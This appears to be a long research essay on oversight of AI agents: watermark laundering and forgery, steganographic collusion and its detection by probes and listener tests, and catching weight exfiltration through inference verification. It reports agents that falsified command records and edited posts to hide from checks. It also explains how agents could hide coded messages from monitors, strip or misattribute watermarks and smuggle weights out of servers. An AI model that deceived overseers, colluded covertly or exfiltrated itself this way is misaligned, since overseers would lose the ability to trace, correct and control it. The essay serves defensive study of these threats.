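People who accept the proof can still dispute its assumptions. Zhang and colleagues argue that judging a text is usually easier than writing it, so a model that can write good responses should also be able to recognise them. They expect both assumptions to become easier to meet as models improve. Their argument seems right for an essay or a product review, but a long technical plan may be much harder to judge.

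Another objection is that the attack in the proof may change the text's meaning. This doesn't matter to a student who needs any good essay, but an agent telling another agent which file to delete must keep the filename intact, so it has fewer acceptable texts to choose from. The same constraint leaves less room for a watermark in the original message, so it is unclear whether the need to preserve meaning helps the defender overall.

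The proof does not rule out "weak" watermarks, which survive copying and a specified range of edits. Zhang and colleagues think weak watermarks can still trace an exact text and make misuse harder, but "will not foil a determined attacker". Since an ordinary paraphrase already removes most of the marks in these tests, the theorem mainly gives developers a reason not to wait for a better watermark that would stop laundering.

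### Agents that don't bother

The best reply to these objections is that a mark needs to survive only what agents actually do, just as many people leave fingerprints even though gloves are cheap. Brookings, a US think tank, takes a similar view of watermarks for AI-generated content in general. It thinks evasion can realistically be made harder, so that most content from popular models remains identifiable, but expects watermarks to be of limited use in high-stakes settings.

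The 2026 incidents give some support to both sides. Agents that told readers who ran them probably wouldn't have paraphrased their messages. But the falsified command records and the edited post in the British test show that agents hid things when they thought someone was checking. None of these agents had a watermark to deal with, so the incidents don't show how they would have responded to one.

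A developer could test this by running agents on marked models in a closed environment, giving them a reason to hide and access to a second model, and measuring how much of their unauthorised text still carried the mark when it left. Some runs should include documents that mention the watermark, since future models will probably have read about watermarks in training. The reply would be right for that generation of agents if most of the text in those runs still carried its mark, but wrong for the agents that matter most if agents regularly had their messages rewritten once they knew about the watermark.

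Real incidents are a less reliable guide, because investigators are more likely to find agents that left their marks in place. Suppose ten agents post harmful text, and eight of them first have another model rewrite it to remove the mark. If investigators find only the other two, every case they know of will have an intact mark. To avoid this bias, the developer would have to start from complete logs of what its agents wrote and then look for that text outside its own systems.

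Marks can also disappear when no one is trying to hide anything. An agent may ask a cheaper model to summarise its notes, or a website may automatically translate the agent's post. The closed test should therefore record whether and why an agent used another model, since routine summarising would weaken the case for watermarks even if no agent considered detection.

### Blaming another company

After rewriting, an agent's text could carry another model's mark, which is worse than carrying none. In the simplest case, no one forges anything. If another company's marked model rewrites the agent's extortion letter, the letter carries that company's genuine watermark. The detector would correctly identify the model that produced the words, but anyone who concluded that this model decided to extort money would be wrong.

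Someone can also change a few words in a genuinely marked text, such as the name in an accusation. The mark survives, as it does after other light edits, even though the model never wrote the altered version. *DHMark* (2026), which proposes a watermark that outsiders can verify, therefore claims only that a match would show that the text contains evidence from an authorised issuer, not that the whole document is unaltered.

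Forging a mark onto new text is harder. When Milis and colleagues rewrote or edited human text without access to a detector, the result passed as marked in at most 0.4% of cases. Some forgers instead learn the pattern from a large sample of marked text. This worked on most texts when the watermark used a window of two tokens, but on at most 3% with a window of three. A longer window makes the pattern harder to learn but also makes the mark easier to erase. If someone changes 10% of the tokens, about 73% of the signal survives with a window of two, 66% with three and only 31% with ten.

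*Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to recognise forgeries made by learning a watermark from samples. A forger can learn which tokens are green after a phrase only if that phrase appears in the sample. Green tokens in a forged text therefore tend to follow phrases from the sample, and they follow other phrases only by chance. The genuine sampler has the key and can favour green tokens after any phrase.

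The test scores each token in a suspicious text 1 if it is green and 0 if it is red, and gives it a second score for how common its phrase is. It calculates the correlation S between the two sets of scores. In the simplest case, S multiplied by the square root of the number of tokens behaves like a z score when the text is genuine. A correlation of 0.1 gives a score of 1 in a 100-token text, which is weak evidence of forgery, but 3.2 in a 1,000-token text, which is strong evidence. The company can join several short texts from the same source to reach that length.

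Genuine text can also show a correlation, because a very common phrase may have only one natural continuation, and the watermark then has no influence on that continuation's colour. Gloaguen and colleagues correct for this by giving the company's model the first 25 tokens of the text and having it continue from there. They then test whether the correlations in the original text and the new continuation differ by more than chance.

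With enough text, the test can reliably catch any of the learned forgeries in the study. It doesn't help if the key has leaked, which could happen if a misbehaving agent had access to the system that stores it. It also doesn't help when an agent asks the other company's model to rewrite its message, because the mark is then genuine, and logs are much better evidence in that case.

Companies restrict access to their detectors partly because they fear forgery and removal. Results from Milis and colleagues suggest that they could allow more access. A public detector that answered only yes or no raised removal by rephrasing from 82% to 93% for the TextSeal-style mark, and forgery stayed at about 1% or less for all the schemes. However, a detector that revealed a score for every token let up to 79% of forgery attempts succeed.

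Milis and colleagues propose marking text with two keys and publishing only one. A forger who works from the public key raises the public score but not the private one, and the company can test for that imbalance. The test caught most forgeries when the forger did not try to limit the imbalance. A forger who did, and who had full token scores, still succeeded on up to 45% of texts, so the company would do better to publish only yes-or-no answers instead of scores.

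### Searching a company's past outputs

A company can also search its records for text that means the same thing as a suspicious text. *CertMark* (2026), a paper on watermarking, cites earlier work on this, titled *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*. The company would store everything its models write and convert each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so a search can find the original even if a paraphrase has replaced most of its words.

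Searching a company's stored outputs for a close match is probably more useful than a better watermark for detecting text that was generated on the company's own servers and then rewritten by another model. The search also works on text that never had a mark, provided the company kept a copy. The case for it is weaker with a short summary, which may resemble thousands of unrelated outputs, or a letter that an agent assembled from several models' answers.

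A larger store of outputs also produces more false matches. Suppose the search wrongly matches two unrelated texts once in a billion comparisons. A company with ten billion stored outputs would get about ten false matches for every text it checked. If it knew the model must have written the text in a particular week, and the model produced 100 million outputs that week, it would expect only 0.1 false matches. Investigators should use dates and other clues to narrow the search before they look at the matches. Long, unusual texts will also produce fewer false matches than an ordinary request for payment.

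A store of past outputs covers only text from the company's own servers, so it misses what a stolen copy writes elsewhere. Any resemblance between the copy's text and something in the store would be a coincidence, and could send investigators after an innocent customer. Rewriting the copy's text can also remove any mark that the weights put in it, since that mark, too, consists of word choices. The planted questions could still work, because a paraphraser may well keep an unusual answer such as "Deutsch".

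### Traces in a model trained on marked text

Even if paraphrasing removes a watermark from a text, a model trained on the marked text can still pick up a detectable trace of the mark. Researchers call such a watermark "radioactive". *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) found that these traces can show with high confidence that someone fine-tuned a model on another model's marked output. Without a watermark, this was difficult to show in the most realistic conditions.

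Sander, Chang and colleagues tested three schemes, including SynthID-Text, by having a model with 14 billion weights solve maths problems and write out its reasoning. They kept about 2,000 to 2,400 correct solutions per scheme and trained a model with three billion weights on them. Then they gave the smaller model the same solutions piece by piece and recorded the token it rated most likely to come next.

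The researchers used the key to check whether these predictions favoured the tokens that the watermark favours. They counted repeated passages only once, and in each solution they used only the first appearance of a given window, so that the model couldn't score well just by copying what it had already read. This left between 1.4 and 2.2 million predictions per scheme. All three marks transferred. In the strongest test of TextSeal, the probability of such a result by chance was about 4 in 10^110.

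The conditions were very favourable because the researchers had the key, the smaller model's predictions and the exact text it had trained on, and all of that text carried the mark. An investigator with only an email from a suspect model has much less information.

Radioactivity could still help if an agent escapes without copying its weights file. The agent might train a small open model on its own answers and send that model out instead. Marks in the original's weights might not carry over to the replica, but the marked training text could leave a trace. This is an inference from the maths experiment, and an investigator would need access to the replica's predictions to look for the trace.

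A model could also influence its successors by slipping text into their training data, such as text that teaches them to share its goals. A radioactivity test could show that a new model had learned from the older model's marked text. But developers often train new models on older models' output deliberately, so a positive result would usually be unsurprising. It also wouldn't show which examples affected the new model or whether the older model had tried to influence its successor.

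A developer worried about its own next model has the easier option of testing the training data for the mark before using it. The test would be much more informative if agents with no authority to write training data had their own key. Any match with that key would be worth investigating, and the developer could remove the text before the new model learned from it. The test would miss examples that another model had paraphrased, even though the paraphrases could teach the new model the same thing.

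## Whether knowing the author reveals a hidden message

An overseer can know which agent wrote a message and still miss a hidden meaning intended for another agent. The agents in the 2026 incidents wrote in plain words, so those cases can't show how often this would happen. The evidence that it can happen comes from theory and from experiments, and in most of the experiments researchers told the agents to collude.

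### The prisoners' problem

The cryptographer Gustavus Simmons described the standard version of this problem in 1984. Two prisoners want to plan an escape, but a warden reads every letter they exchange. The warden would stop anything in an obvious cipher, so the prisoners have to hide the plan in letters that look ordinary. The warden knows who wrote each letter, but that doesn't help reveal the hidden plan.

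In 1998, Christian Cachin turned the warden's task into a statistical test, as *Provably Secure Disambiguating Neural Linguistic Steganography* (2024) explains. The warden has to decide whether a letter comes from the distribution of ordinary letters, P, or from the distribution of letters with secrets in them, Q. Cachin measured how far apart these are with relative entropy:

D = Σ P(x) ln(P(x) / Q(x))

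The sum runs over every possible letter x. D is zero only when messages with and without a secret have identical distributions. The secret is then perfectly hidden, because no test of the messages alone can do better than guessing.

Suppose an agent normally opens 70% of its emails with "Hi" and 30% with "Hello". It agrees with a partner that "Hi" means "go ahead" and "Hello" means "wait", and it needs to send each signal equally often. "Hello" now opens half its emails, and D is about 0.08 per email. Ghanem (2026), in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, uses a standard inequality to turn D into a limit on any detector:

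detection rate ≤ false positive rate + √(D/2)

At a false positive rate of 1%, a warden who sees one email therefore has at most a 21% chance of detecting the code. But D adds up over independent emails, and after 100 emails the limit no longer guarantees the agents a low chance of detection. The warden would count about 50 emails that open with "Hello" instead of the usual 30, an excess of more than four standard deviations.

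Agents that share a secret key could avoid this. They can use the key to vary what each greeting means so that "Hello" still opens 30% of the emails and the choice looks random to everyone else. D is then zero, and reading more emails doesn't help. *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (2024) proves that hiding is perfect exactly when the method pairs secrets with innocent texts so that every text keeps its ordinary probability.

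How much agents can hide in a text depends on how freely it can be worded. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) shows that, for a large class of simple text sources, the number of hidden bits can come close to the text's entropy, which measures that freedom. Watermarks depend on the same freedom, so the long, flexibly worded messages that are best for provenance can also hide the most information.

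### A watermark is a hidden signal too

Watermarked text carries a hidden signal, much like a prisoner's letter, but the AI company wants the signal there, and it usually shows only which company's model produced the text. The two also share some mathematics. *Perfectly Secure Steganography* uses a link between watermarking codes and perfect hiding to calculate how much information a text or other medium can conceal.

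A text can therefore carry both a genuine watermark and a secret message. Suppose two agents have agreed that any mention of a late shipment means "delete the files". One of them writes a friendly 300-word email about a late shipment, and the company's sampler watermarks it as usual. The detector correctly reports that the company's model wrote the email, but it doesn't reveal the instruction to delete the files.

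The watermark and the hidden message could interfere with each other if the message determined nearly every word, because the sampler would then have few choices left to mark. But collusion often requires very little information. In Ghanem's example of agents rigging an auction, the hidden message is who should win the round, and naming one of eight bidders takes three bits. That would leave nearly all the wording available for the watermark.

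### Two places to hide a message

Whether a company can block a hidden message by controlling the sampler depends on where the message is.

A hidden message may be in the sampler's random draws. Someone who controls the sampler can replace its random numbers with an encrypted message that looks just as random. The model's probabilities stay the same, so the text looks normal, but a receiver with the key can recover the message. This kind of method can achieve perfect hiding.

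A model that only sends its probabilities to the company's sampler can't hide a message in the random draws, because it doesn't control them. To do so, it would have to predict its own probabilities and imitate the sampling internally. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* lists both abilities among the requirements for perfect hiding, along with a shared secret key as long as the message. The company can also check afterwards whether anyone tampered with the sampler by recomputing the text with the same random seed.

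This protection has a gap, because an agent with tools might be able to run a second model on a machine it controls and send that model's text as its own. A watermark could help detect this. When an agent copies text word for word, its model is nearly certain of each next token, so the company's sampler can add almost no watermark. Every long message from an agent on the company's own servers should carry the mark, so an unmarked one would suggest that the text came from somewhere else. This is an inference from how watermarks work, and the check would produce many false leads, since agents also copy web pages, error messages and each other's notes for good reasons.

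The message may instead be hidden in the model's choice of words. If an agent decides to open with "Hello" because that means "wait", the model gives "Hello" nearly all the probability before sampling, and the company's sampler correctly picks it. Rerunning the model to check the text finds nothing wrong, because the model did produce those probabilities. A watermark that changes only the source of the sampler's randomness also leaves the message intact.

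A code of this kind is usually imperfect because it changes how often the agent uses certain words. It could still be hard to detect if the agent sends few messages or if nobody knows how it normally writes.

### Experiments on secret collusion

*Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (2024) explains when agents would have a reason to hide their cooperation. Suppose honest agents earn 10 points for a task, colluding agents earn 14, and overseers deduct 8 points if they notice the collusion. Open collusion then earns 6 points and secret collusion earns 14. Training that rewards points would favour secret collusion even if nobody wanted the agents to deceive anyone.

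The experiments used GPT-4 and older models. In one scenario, an agent passed insider information about a company to a user while a monitor read its messages. Models at the time had limited ability to hide messages, but GPT-4 was much better at it than its predecessors. This ability also grew faster than the ability of equally capable overseers to detect hidden messages. The paper's countermeasures included filtering training data, restricting access to certain tools and instructing agents not to collude.

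These results are now mainly of historical interest. *Tool Use Enables Undetectable Steganography in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Rippin, Marshall and colleagues, June 2026) concludes that the main obstacle for tool-using agents is now agreeing on a steganographic scheme, not carrying one out.

If so, overseers should especially watch places where agents could reach such an agreement, like private channels and shared files. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Updates in Cooperative AI* describes an audit called Colosseum, which found that most off-the-shelf models were susceptible to collusion when they had a secret channel. Knowing the author helps with this oversight because a company can look up which agents have had a chance to talk privately.

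### Watching how the listener reacts

A message with a perfectly hidden code looks innocent, but the agent that receives it still has to act on it. Denamganaï (2026), in *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening*, turns this into a test with four steps:

1. Take a logged message and have a model reword it without changing its meaning.
2. Give the receiving agent's logged instructions and history to a fresh copy of its model, once with the original message and once with the reworded one, and compare what it does.
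3. Repeat this with an "outsider", another copy of the same model that hasn't seen the receiver's private instructions or notes.
4. Subtract the outsider's change in behaviour from the receiver's.

If the message means only what it says, rewording it should make little difference to how the receiver or an outside agent behaves. If the wording contains a code, rewording the message should change the receiver's behaviour but not the outsider's.

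To measure the change, the test repeats each step several times, adds up how much the probability of each action differs, and halves the total. Suppose the receiver lowers its price in 90% of replies to the original message and holds it in 10%. After the message is reworded, the receiver lowers the price in 40% of replies and holds it in 60%. Both differences are 0.5, so the change is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Denamganaï also subtracts the change that chance alone would produce.

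The experiment used simulated markets, each with three sellers and three buyers. Two of the sellers earned a bonus from their combined profit, and in some markets the first letter of one's message told the other whether to hold or lower its price. The gap between receiver and outsider was 0.59 in markets with the code and −0.01 in those without it. The gap was still about 0.5 when the sender also stated an intention in plain words, whether or not that intention agreed with the code.

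Reading the messages worked much worse. Given only the first seller's messages, Claude Haiku 5.5 reported collusion in none of the 50 markets. Given every seller's messages, it reported collusion in nine of the ten markets where nobody was colluding, because honest sellers also discussed minimum prices. It flagged only six of the ten markets where the sellers used the code without stating an intention.

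An overseer could have found the code in this experiment by reading the logs, so these results are less useful than they look. The test requires the receiver's logged instructions, and those instructions explained the code. The receiver's own notes also mentioned the code in all 40 of the moments that Denamganaï sampled from these markets. The test would add more if the logs were too long to read or if the agents had disguised their record of the agreement.

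The test has other limitations. If the code is in weights that the agents share with the outsider, the outsider can decode it too, and the difference between their reactions shrinks. Two agents that have developed a harmless shorthand might also react differently from an outsider. Denamganaï lists this as a question for future work, along with codes that nobody taught the agents.

### Reading agents' internal activity

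A company that runs the agents can also examine their models' activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes while it processes text. A probe is a small classifier that learns which activation patterns tend to occur in, for example, colluding agents.

Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) built NARCBench, a set of tests for such probes, in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*. They trained the probes on simulated committees of four agents, in which two colluders tried to steer a vote. A probe gives each agent a suspicion score, and several methods combine these into a group score. One method subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest. If the scores are 3.0, 2.6, 0.2 and 0, the result is 2.7, which suggests that two agents are behaving differently from the other two.

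The researchers then tested the probes on blackjack without retraining them. One agent counted cards and used ordinary table talk to tell a teammate when to bet more. The two invented a new code for each game. The researchers measured success with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen colluding game scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The best method for each of four open models reached an AUROC between 0.99 and 1.00.

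A model that read the table talk did far worse. According to Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?*, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged every game, honest or not, when the researchers told it to look for suspicious behaviour.

Twenty honest games per model are too few to establish a low false positive rate. A detector that wrongly flagged 10% of honest games would have about a one-in-eight chance of flagging none of the 20. On a more varied set of tasks, including sabotaged code reviews and slanted news, the best method caught only 38% of colluding groups at a false positive rate of 1%.

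The probes also did worse when nobody had told the agents to collude. Rose and colleagues used a task in which two agents check each other's work, but a software bug cuts their messages too short for a proper check. At least one agent approved work it couldn't verify in 229 of 480 rounds. The best method scored 0.73, and three of the five were no better than guessing. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that some of these agents may have shown poor judgement rather than colluded, so it isn't clear what a perfect detector should have found.

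Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, give a reason to doubt even the good results. In the earlier tests, every colluder had been told to collude and no honest agent had, so a probe could score perfectly by recognising the instruction, whether or not the agent followed it. Mohsin and Rahman therefore added agents that received the instruction and refused. They also trained a stricter probe with these refusers among its honest examples, and another on agents that had all received the same instruction and could choose whether to collude.

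| | Probe trained the published way | Stricter probe | Probe trained on agents' choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling colluders from refusers (AUROC) | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| The same, with the instruction removed | Not reported | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Attempts caught before the vote, at a 1% false positive rate | 6% | 86% | 45% (best version) |

The stricter probe does very well when the model sees the instruction, but much worse when the researchers delete it from the text. Most of the probe's success therefore came from detecting that an agent had received the instruction, which a company can usually find out by reading the agent's prompt. The probe would be more useful if an attacker had slipped the instruction into a document, or the goal was in the model's weights. Mohsin and Rahman tested the second case by training a collusive goal into some agents, and the stricter probe separated them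 from honest agents with an AUROC of 0.995. But at the alarm threshold from the earlier tests, it also flagged at least a fifth of the honest groups.

Their tests also show that a transcript can contain little evidence of collusion. In 57% of the attempts, no colluder publicly argued for the group's secret goal before the vote. The best detector they could build from the agents' public positions caught only 5% of all attempts at a 1% false positive rate. Perfect attribution wouldn't have raised this figure, because every message already had its author's name on it.

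### When the agents have different owners

Probing a model requires access to it, and replaying an agent's decisions requires its logs. A company can't do either with another company's agents, so Ghanem's proposed detector uses only what an outsider might see, which is messages, tool calls and their timing. It looks for unusual word patterns, odd timing, and links between what one agent says and what happens later.

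One of the detector's tests checks whether an apparent link between agents could be due to chance. Suppose Agent B wins an auction nearly every time Agent A mentions delivery dates. The test randomly reassigns the agents' names in the records many times and counts how often an equally strong link appears. If this almost never happens, A and B deserve a closer look. The test works without decoding any messages, but it requires accurate records of who wrote them. If one agent posts under five names, or five agents share one, the link may disappear. Reliable authorship therefore helps in the search for collusion, even though it doesn't reveal what a message means.

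Mohsin and Rahman cite work by Makins and colleagues, who split an attack across several copies of a model. The attack got past monitors that checked one copy at a time, unless the defender knew which copies belonged together.

Nobody knows yet how well Ghanem's detector works. The paper states that all the numbers in its results tables are placeholders for experiments still to come. Its theoretical limit on detection doesn't depend on those experiments. If D is 0.005 per message, any detector's detection rate on a single message can exceed its false positive rate by at most 5 percentage points. The limit rises to 50 points after 100 independent messages, or about 35 if the overseer sees only half of them. Collecting messages from several companies would therefore help against imperfect codes, but not against a code for which D is zero.

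### Collusion through true statements

Agents may not need a code to collude. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* describes work by Guo and colleagues in which agents colluded through statements that were true and looked harmless individually. Tools that search for steganography can't detect this kind of collusion, because the wording contains no hidden message.

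Suppose three companies' agents bid for a city's cleaning contracts. One of them writes on a shared forum, "Our vans are fully booked in March." This is true, and a customer might want to know it. But the competing agents can conclude that they will face less competition in March and raise their prices. If a different company announces each month that it is busy, the three can take turns winning at high prices without agreeing to do so.

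Denamganaï's test would find nothing here because a reworded message still says that the vans are busy, so the other agents react the same way. Agents that share a financial interest may not need the forum. In Denamganaï's market, neither the listening test nor the model reading the messages could identify sellers that shared a bonus but used no code.

An overseer has a better chance of noticing the result of collusion than the hidden message. Colosseum measures how far a group falls short of the best outcome it could have reached by cooperating properly, which could reveal harmful coordination even if every message looks innocent. In the cleaning example, a city could compare the winning bids with the contractors' costs and check whether the companies take turns winning. High prices can have other causes, so these findings would only be a reason to investigate. Investigators would then want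 to know which agents had exchanged messages beforehand.

### Rewriting messages also weakens the mark

Cachin's warden only reads the letters, but a company can also have another model rewrite every message before it reaches the receiving agent. Rewriting should destroy a code based on first letters or unusual synonyms, but it also removes most of a watermark, as the paraphrasing tests showed. The rewriting model can't remove one signal and keep the other, because both consist of small choices of wording.

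Rewriting a text doesn't always remove a hidden message. Denamganaï cites an experiment by Roger and Greenblatt in which rewriting reduced the capacity of their hiding schemes to about three bits per kilobyte of text. At that rate, about 170 words could still identify one of eight options, enough to name the winner of a small auction. Mathew and colleagues found that receivers could still read a one-bit message more than 90% of the time when the scheme had been optimised against rewriting. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* adds that rewriting often makes agents worse at their tasks and doesn't remove any message carried by the choice of what to say.

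*Semantic Behavioral Watermarking* (2026) proposes putting a watermark in an agent's behaviour instead of its wording, so that paraphrasing its messages wouldn't remove the mark. The paper acknowledges that the mark can't withstand some attacks that copy it, and describes watermarks as evidence of provenance, not proof of identity. Anything that preserves a mark through rewriting could also preserve a secret message. For example, if an agent can be identified by its choice of tools, it could also use that choice to signal a partner to go ahead.

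The company can avoid most of the conflict by storing each original message with its author's name, testing the watermark if it needs to, and only then rewriting the message. If the rewriting model adds its own watermark, the new version will still identify the company, and the stored original will show which agent wrote it. When the agents belong to different companies, the receiving company can do the rewriting and keep the marked original. This is an inference from how the two defences work, and the approach does not help an outsider who has only the rewritten text.

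The company could also reword copies of the messages and leave the live ones unchanged, as Denamganaï's test does. That preserves both the watermark and the agents' performance. But the test requires a record of what the receiver did, so it can find a code only after the receiver has had a chance to act on it. Rewriting every live message, by contrast, can stop some codes from getting through.

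## Whether checking a server's output can catch weights being smuggled out

Colluding agents may need to hide only a few bits, but a large model's weights take up trillions. A thief who hides weights in a server's ordinary replies therefore needs a huge amount of text, which the company can compare with what its model should have written. This comparison, called inference verification, is the strictest form of provenance. Watermarks are designed to survive some editing, but inference verification checks whether the model would have produced each token from the same prompt and random numbers, so even one changed token can count as evidence.

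Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024) proposed capping how much data a model's servers can send out, since weights are far larger than most secrets. But a company can't simply block replies to paying customers, so any cap has to leave room for them. An attacker who controls the server could hide stolen data in those replies by using it to choose between equally good words, while an accomplice posing as a customer collects the replies.

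### Recomputing a reply with the same seed

Rinberg and colleagues worked out a defence in their 2025 paper, *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*. They set up the problem as a game:

1. The attacker inside the server receives a random string of bits, which stands for a piece of the weights, and the random seed for one reply.
2. The attacker writes a reply that is supposed to carry the string.
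3. A warden either passes the reply or flags it.
4. If the reply passes, the accomplice tries to recover the string, and the attacker wins only if every bit is right.

A good warden rarely flags honest replies and keeps the attacker's chance of success close to that of guessing. In the hardest version of the game, the accomplice also knows the seed.

The seed is the number that starts the sampler's random number generator, and it is the warden's main advantage. Without it, the warden can only check whether a reply looks like something the model might write. Many different replies would pass, including one in which the attacker had replaced the random draws with an encrypted message. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, show that a known seed leaves the server almost no freedom. They study a common kind of sampler that gives each candidate token the score

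z = ℓ + T × g

Here ℓ is the model's raw score for the token, T is the temperature and g is a random number that depends on the seed. The sampler picks the token with the highest z. At a temperature of 1, this is Aaronson's watermark rule in another form, with ln p in place of ℓ and −ln(−ln u) in place of g. In the earlier weather example, z is 0.01 for "overcast" and 1.05 for "grey", so an honest server sends "grey". If a server sends "overcast" instead, the warden sees a gap of 1.04.

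The company logs every prompt, reply and seed, and a separate server with a trusted copy of the model checks a random sample. For each position in a logged reply, the server works out which token should have followed the ones before it. This is several times faster than generating a new reply, because the server can process all the positions at once. A new reply would also diverge from the logged one after the first difference.

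The sample can be small. If 1% of replies carry stolen data, 460 randomly chosen replies have a 99% chance of including at least one of them, as long as the attacker can't predict which replies the company will check.

### Allowing for honest errors

Honest servers don't reproduce their own output exactly, so flagging every token that doesn't match would also flag honest servers. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on the hardware and on how many other requests the server is handling. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which a large model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always taking its most likely token, and produced 80 different outputs.

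Rounding errors are tiny, though, and change the result only when two tokens are nearly tied. In tests by Karvonen and colleagues, over 98% of tokens matched exactly, and where they didn't, there were usually only two or three alternatives. Noise could easily cause a gap of 0.01 between the right token and the one the server sent, but it is much less likely to cause a gap of 1.04.

Rinberg and colleagues use the gap to estimate how likely it is that honest noise produced the token. They classify the token as safe if that likelihood is above a chosen threshold. If it is below the threshold, the token is "suspicious" if it was among the model's few most likely tokens and "dangerous" if it wasn't.

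The threshold also limits how much data can get through. If only one token is acceptable at some position, the attacker has no choice there and can't hide anything. If two are acceptable, the choice between them can carry one bit. For a whole reply,

hidden bits ≤ Σ log₂(Nₜ)

where Nₜ is the number of acceptable tokens at position t. Rinberg and colleagues found that only about 2% of tokens had a real alternative. If each of these had exactly one, a 500-token reply could carry about 10 bits.

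Rinberg and colleagues tested the check on four open models with 3 to 30 billion weights, using 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations. On the largest, a Qwen model, it limited hidden data to less than 0.5% of the theoretical maximum while wrongly flagging fewer than one honest token in 10,000. They describe this as slowing a thief down by a factor of more than 200.

The 200-fold slowdown slightly overstates the protection because it assumes an attacker who would otherwise hide about 17 bits per token, a theoretical maximum that could be reached only by sending complete gibberish. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, assume that readable text can hide up to about 5 bits per word, or roughly 4 per token. Against an attacker limited to that rate, the slowdown is about 45-fold. Kezins (2026), in *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against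 Gumbel-Based Inference Verification*, measured a limit of 0.07 to 0.12 hidden bits per token on ordinary prompts, but found that an attacker who controls the prompts can cut the slowdown from 200-fold to between 60-fold and 118-fold.

Checking a server's output can also reveal ordinary serving problems, so companies have a reason to do it even if they think weight theft is unlikely. Karvonen and colleagues could tell within 300 tokens that a server was running a cheaper, compressed version of a model. They also mention a bug at Anthropic that for weeks kept the most likely tokens from being picked. Recomputing replies should reveal this kind of fault.

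### A test that can run indefinitely

Even with only one false flag per 10,000 tokens, a company that checked a billion tokens a day would get 100,000 false flags daily. It could require stronger evidence before acting, but then a patient attacker could keep the evidence in each reply just below the threshold. To catch such an attacker, the company needs to add up weak evidence over many replies, and Rinberg and colleagues leave open how to do this.

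Adding it up is harder than it sounds, because an ordinary test's false positive rate applies to a single look at the data. A company that looks again after every reply gets a new chance to be wrong each time. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, solve this with a running test that works like a series of bets against the server's honesty. The evidence starts at 1, and after each reply the test multiplies it by

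E = 1 + λ(A − q)

A is 1 if the reply contains a mismatch at a point where the right token was clearly ahead, and 0 otherwise. The company uses a trusted period to set q, a cautious upper estimate of the fraction of honest replies that contain such a mismatch. The stake λ depends only on earlier replies, and it is zero unless the fraction of them with such a mismatch exceeds q.

Suppose q is 10% and λ is 5. A reply with a clear mismatch multiplies the evidence by 5.5, and a reply without one halves it. If the server is honest, the average factor is at most 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the evidence does not grow on average. If an attack causes clear mismatches in half of all replies, the evidence typically passes 200 after about 11 replies.

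The test raises an alarm at 200. A gambler who starts with £1 and plays only fair games has at most a 1-in-200 chance of ever reaching £200, and the same mathematics limits the chance of a false alarm to 0.5%, provided q is not set too low. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues allow another 0.5% for the chance that it is, so the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%. They also average seven versions of the test, each with a different definition of "clearly ahead", so that they don't have to guess in advance which will work best.

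In tests on four open models, the method caught every simulated attack when the attacker didn't know the seed, usually within 6 to 14 replies, and never raised a false alarm. A simpler alarm, triggered by the first token classed as dangerous under Rinberg and colleagues' rules, caught none of these attacks and went off in every honest run. It missed the attacks because the attacker used only tokens the model ranked highly, and it raised false alarms because noise in honest runs occasionally produced an unlikely token.

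An attacker who knows the seed can choose to deviate only where two tokens were nearly tied, which looks much more like rounding error. The table shows how often the test caught this attacker within 250 replies, with the hidden bits per token in brackets.

| Model | Slowest attack | Medium | Fastest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion weights | 0% (0.007) | 46% (0.018) | 100% (0.036) |
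| Qwen3, 32 billion | 6% (0.010) | 100% (0.026) | 100% (0.047) |
| OLMoE, 7 billion | 0% (0.010) | 0% (0.024) | 2% (0.046) |
| Qwen3-A3B, 30 billion | 0% (0.007) | 0% (0.017) | 0% (0.030) |

The last two are mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token. A tiny rounding error may change which part they use, which can change the scores a lot. Even with an honest server, about 1.7% of their tokens mismatched, compared with about 0.5% for the other two, so the attacker had more ordinary mismatches to hide among. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues warn that four models are too few to conclude that the mixture-of-experts design causes the difference.

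Waiting for more than 250 replies would help only if the attack caused more clear mismatches than q allows, and q was quite high in the experiment because it came from just 125 honest replies. Under the paper's formula, even a kind of mismatch that never appeared in those replies gets a q of 5.6%. If it never appeared in 12,500 honest replies, its q would be 0.06%. A large company could collect that many quickly, so the test might do considerably better in practice.

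The 1% guarantee also assumes that the prompts, hardware and software stay much the same after the trusted period. A surge of unusual but innocent prompts could cause a false alarm. If someone already controlled the server during the trusted period, the theft would count as normal in the test.

### How long smuggling would take

A limit on hidden bits per token becomes useful once it is translated into days. Brown and colleagues give a formula for this, which for text comes to

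days = compressed size of the weights in bits / (tokens per day × hidden bits per token)

Suppose a model has 500 billion weights of 16 bits each, or 8 trillion bits, and the thief can hide data in a billion tokens a day. At 10 hidden bits per token, a generous assumption, the theft takes 800 days. If verification cuts the rate to 0.05 bits per token, the theft takes 160,000 days, or about 440 years.

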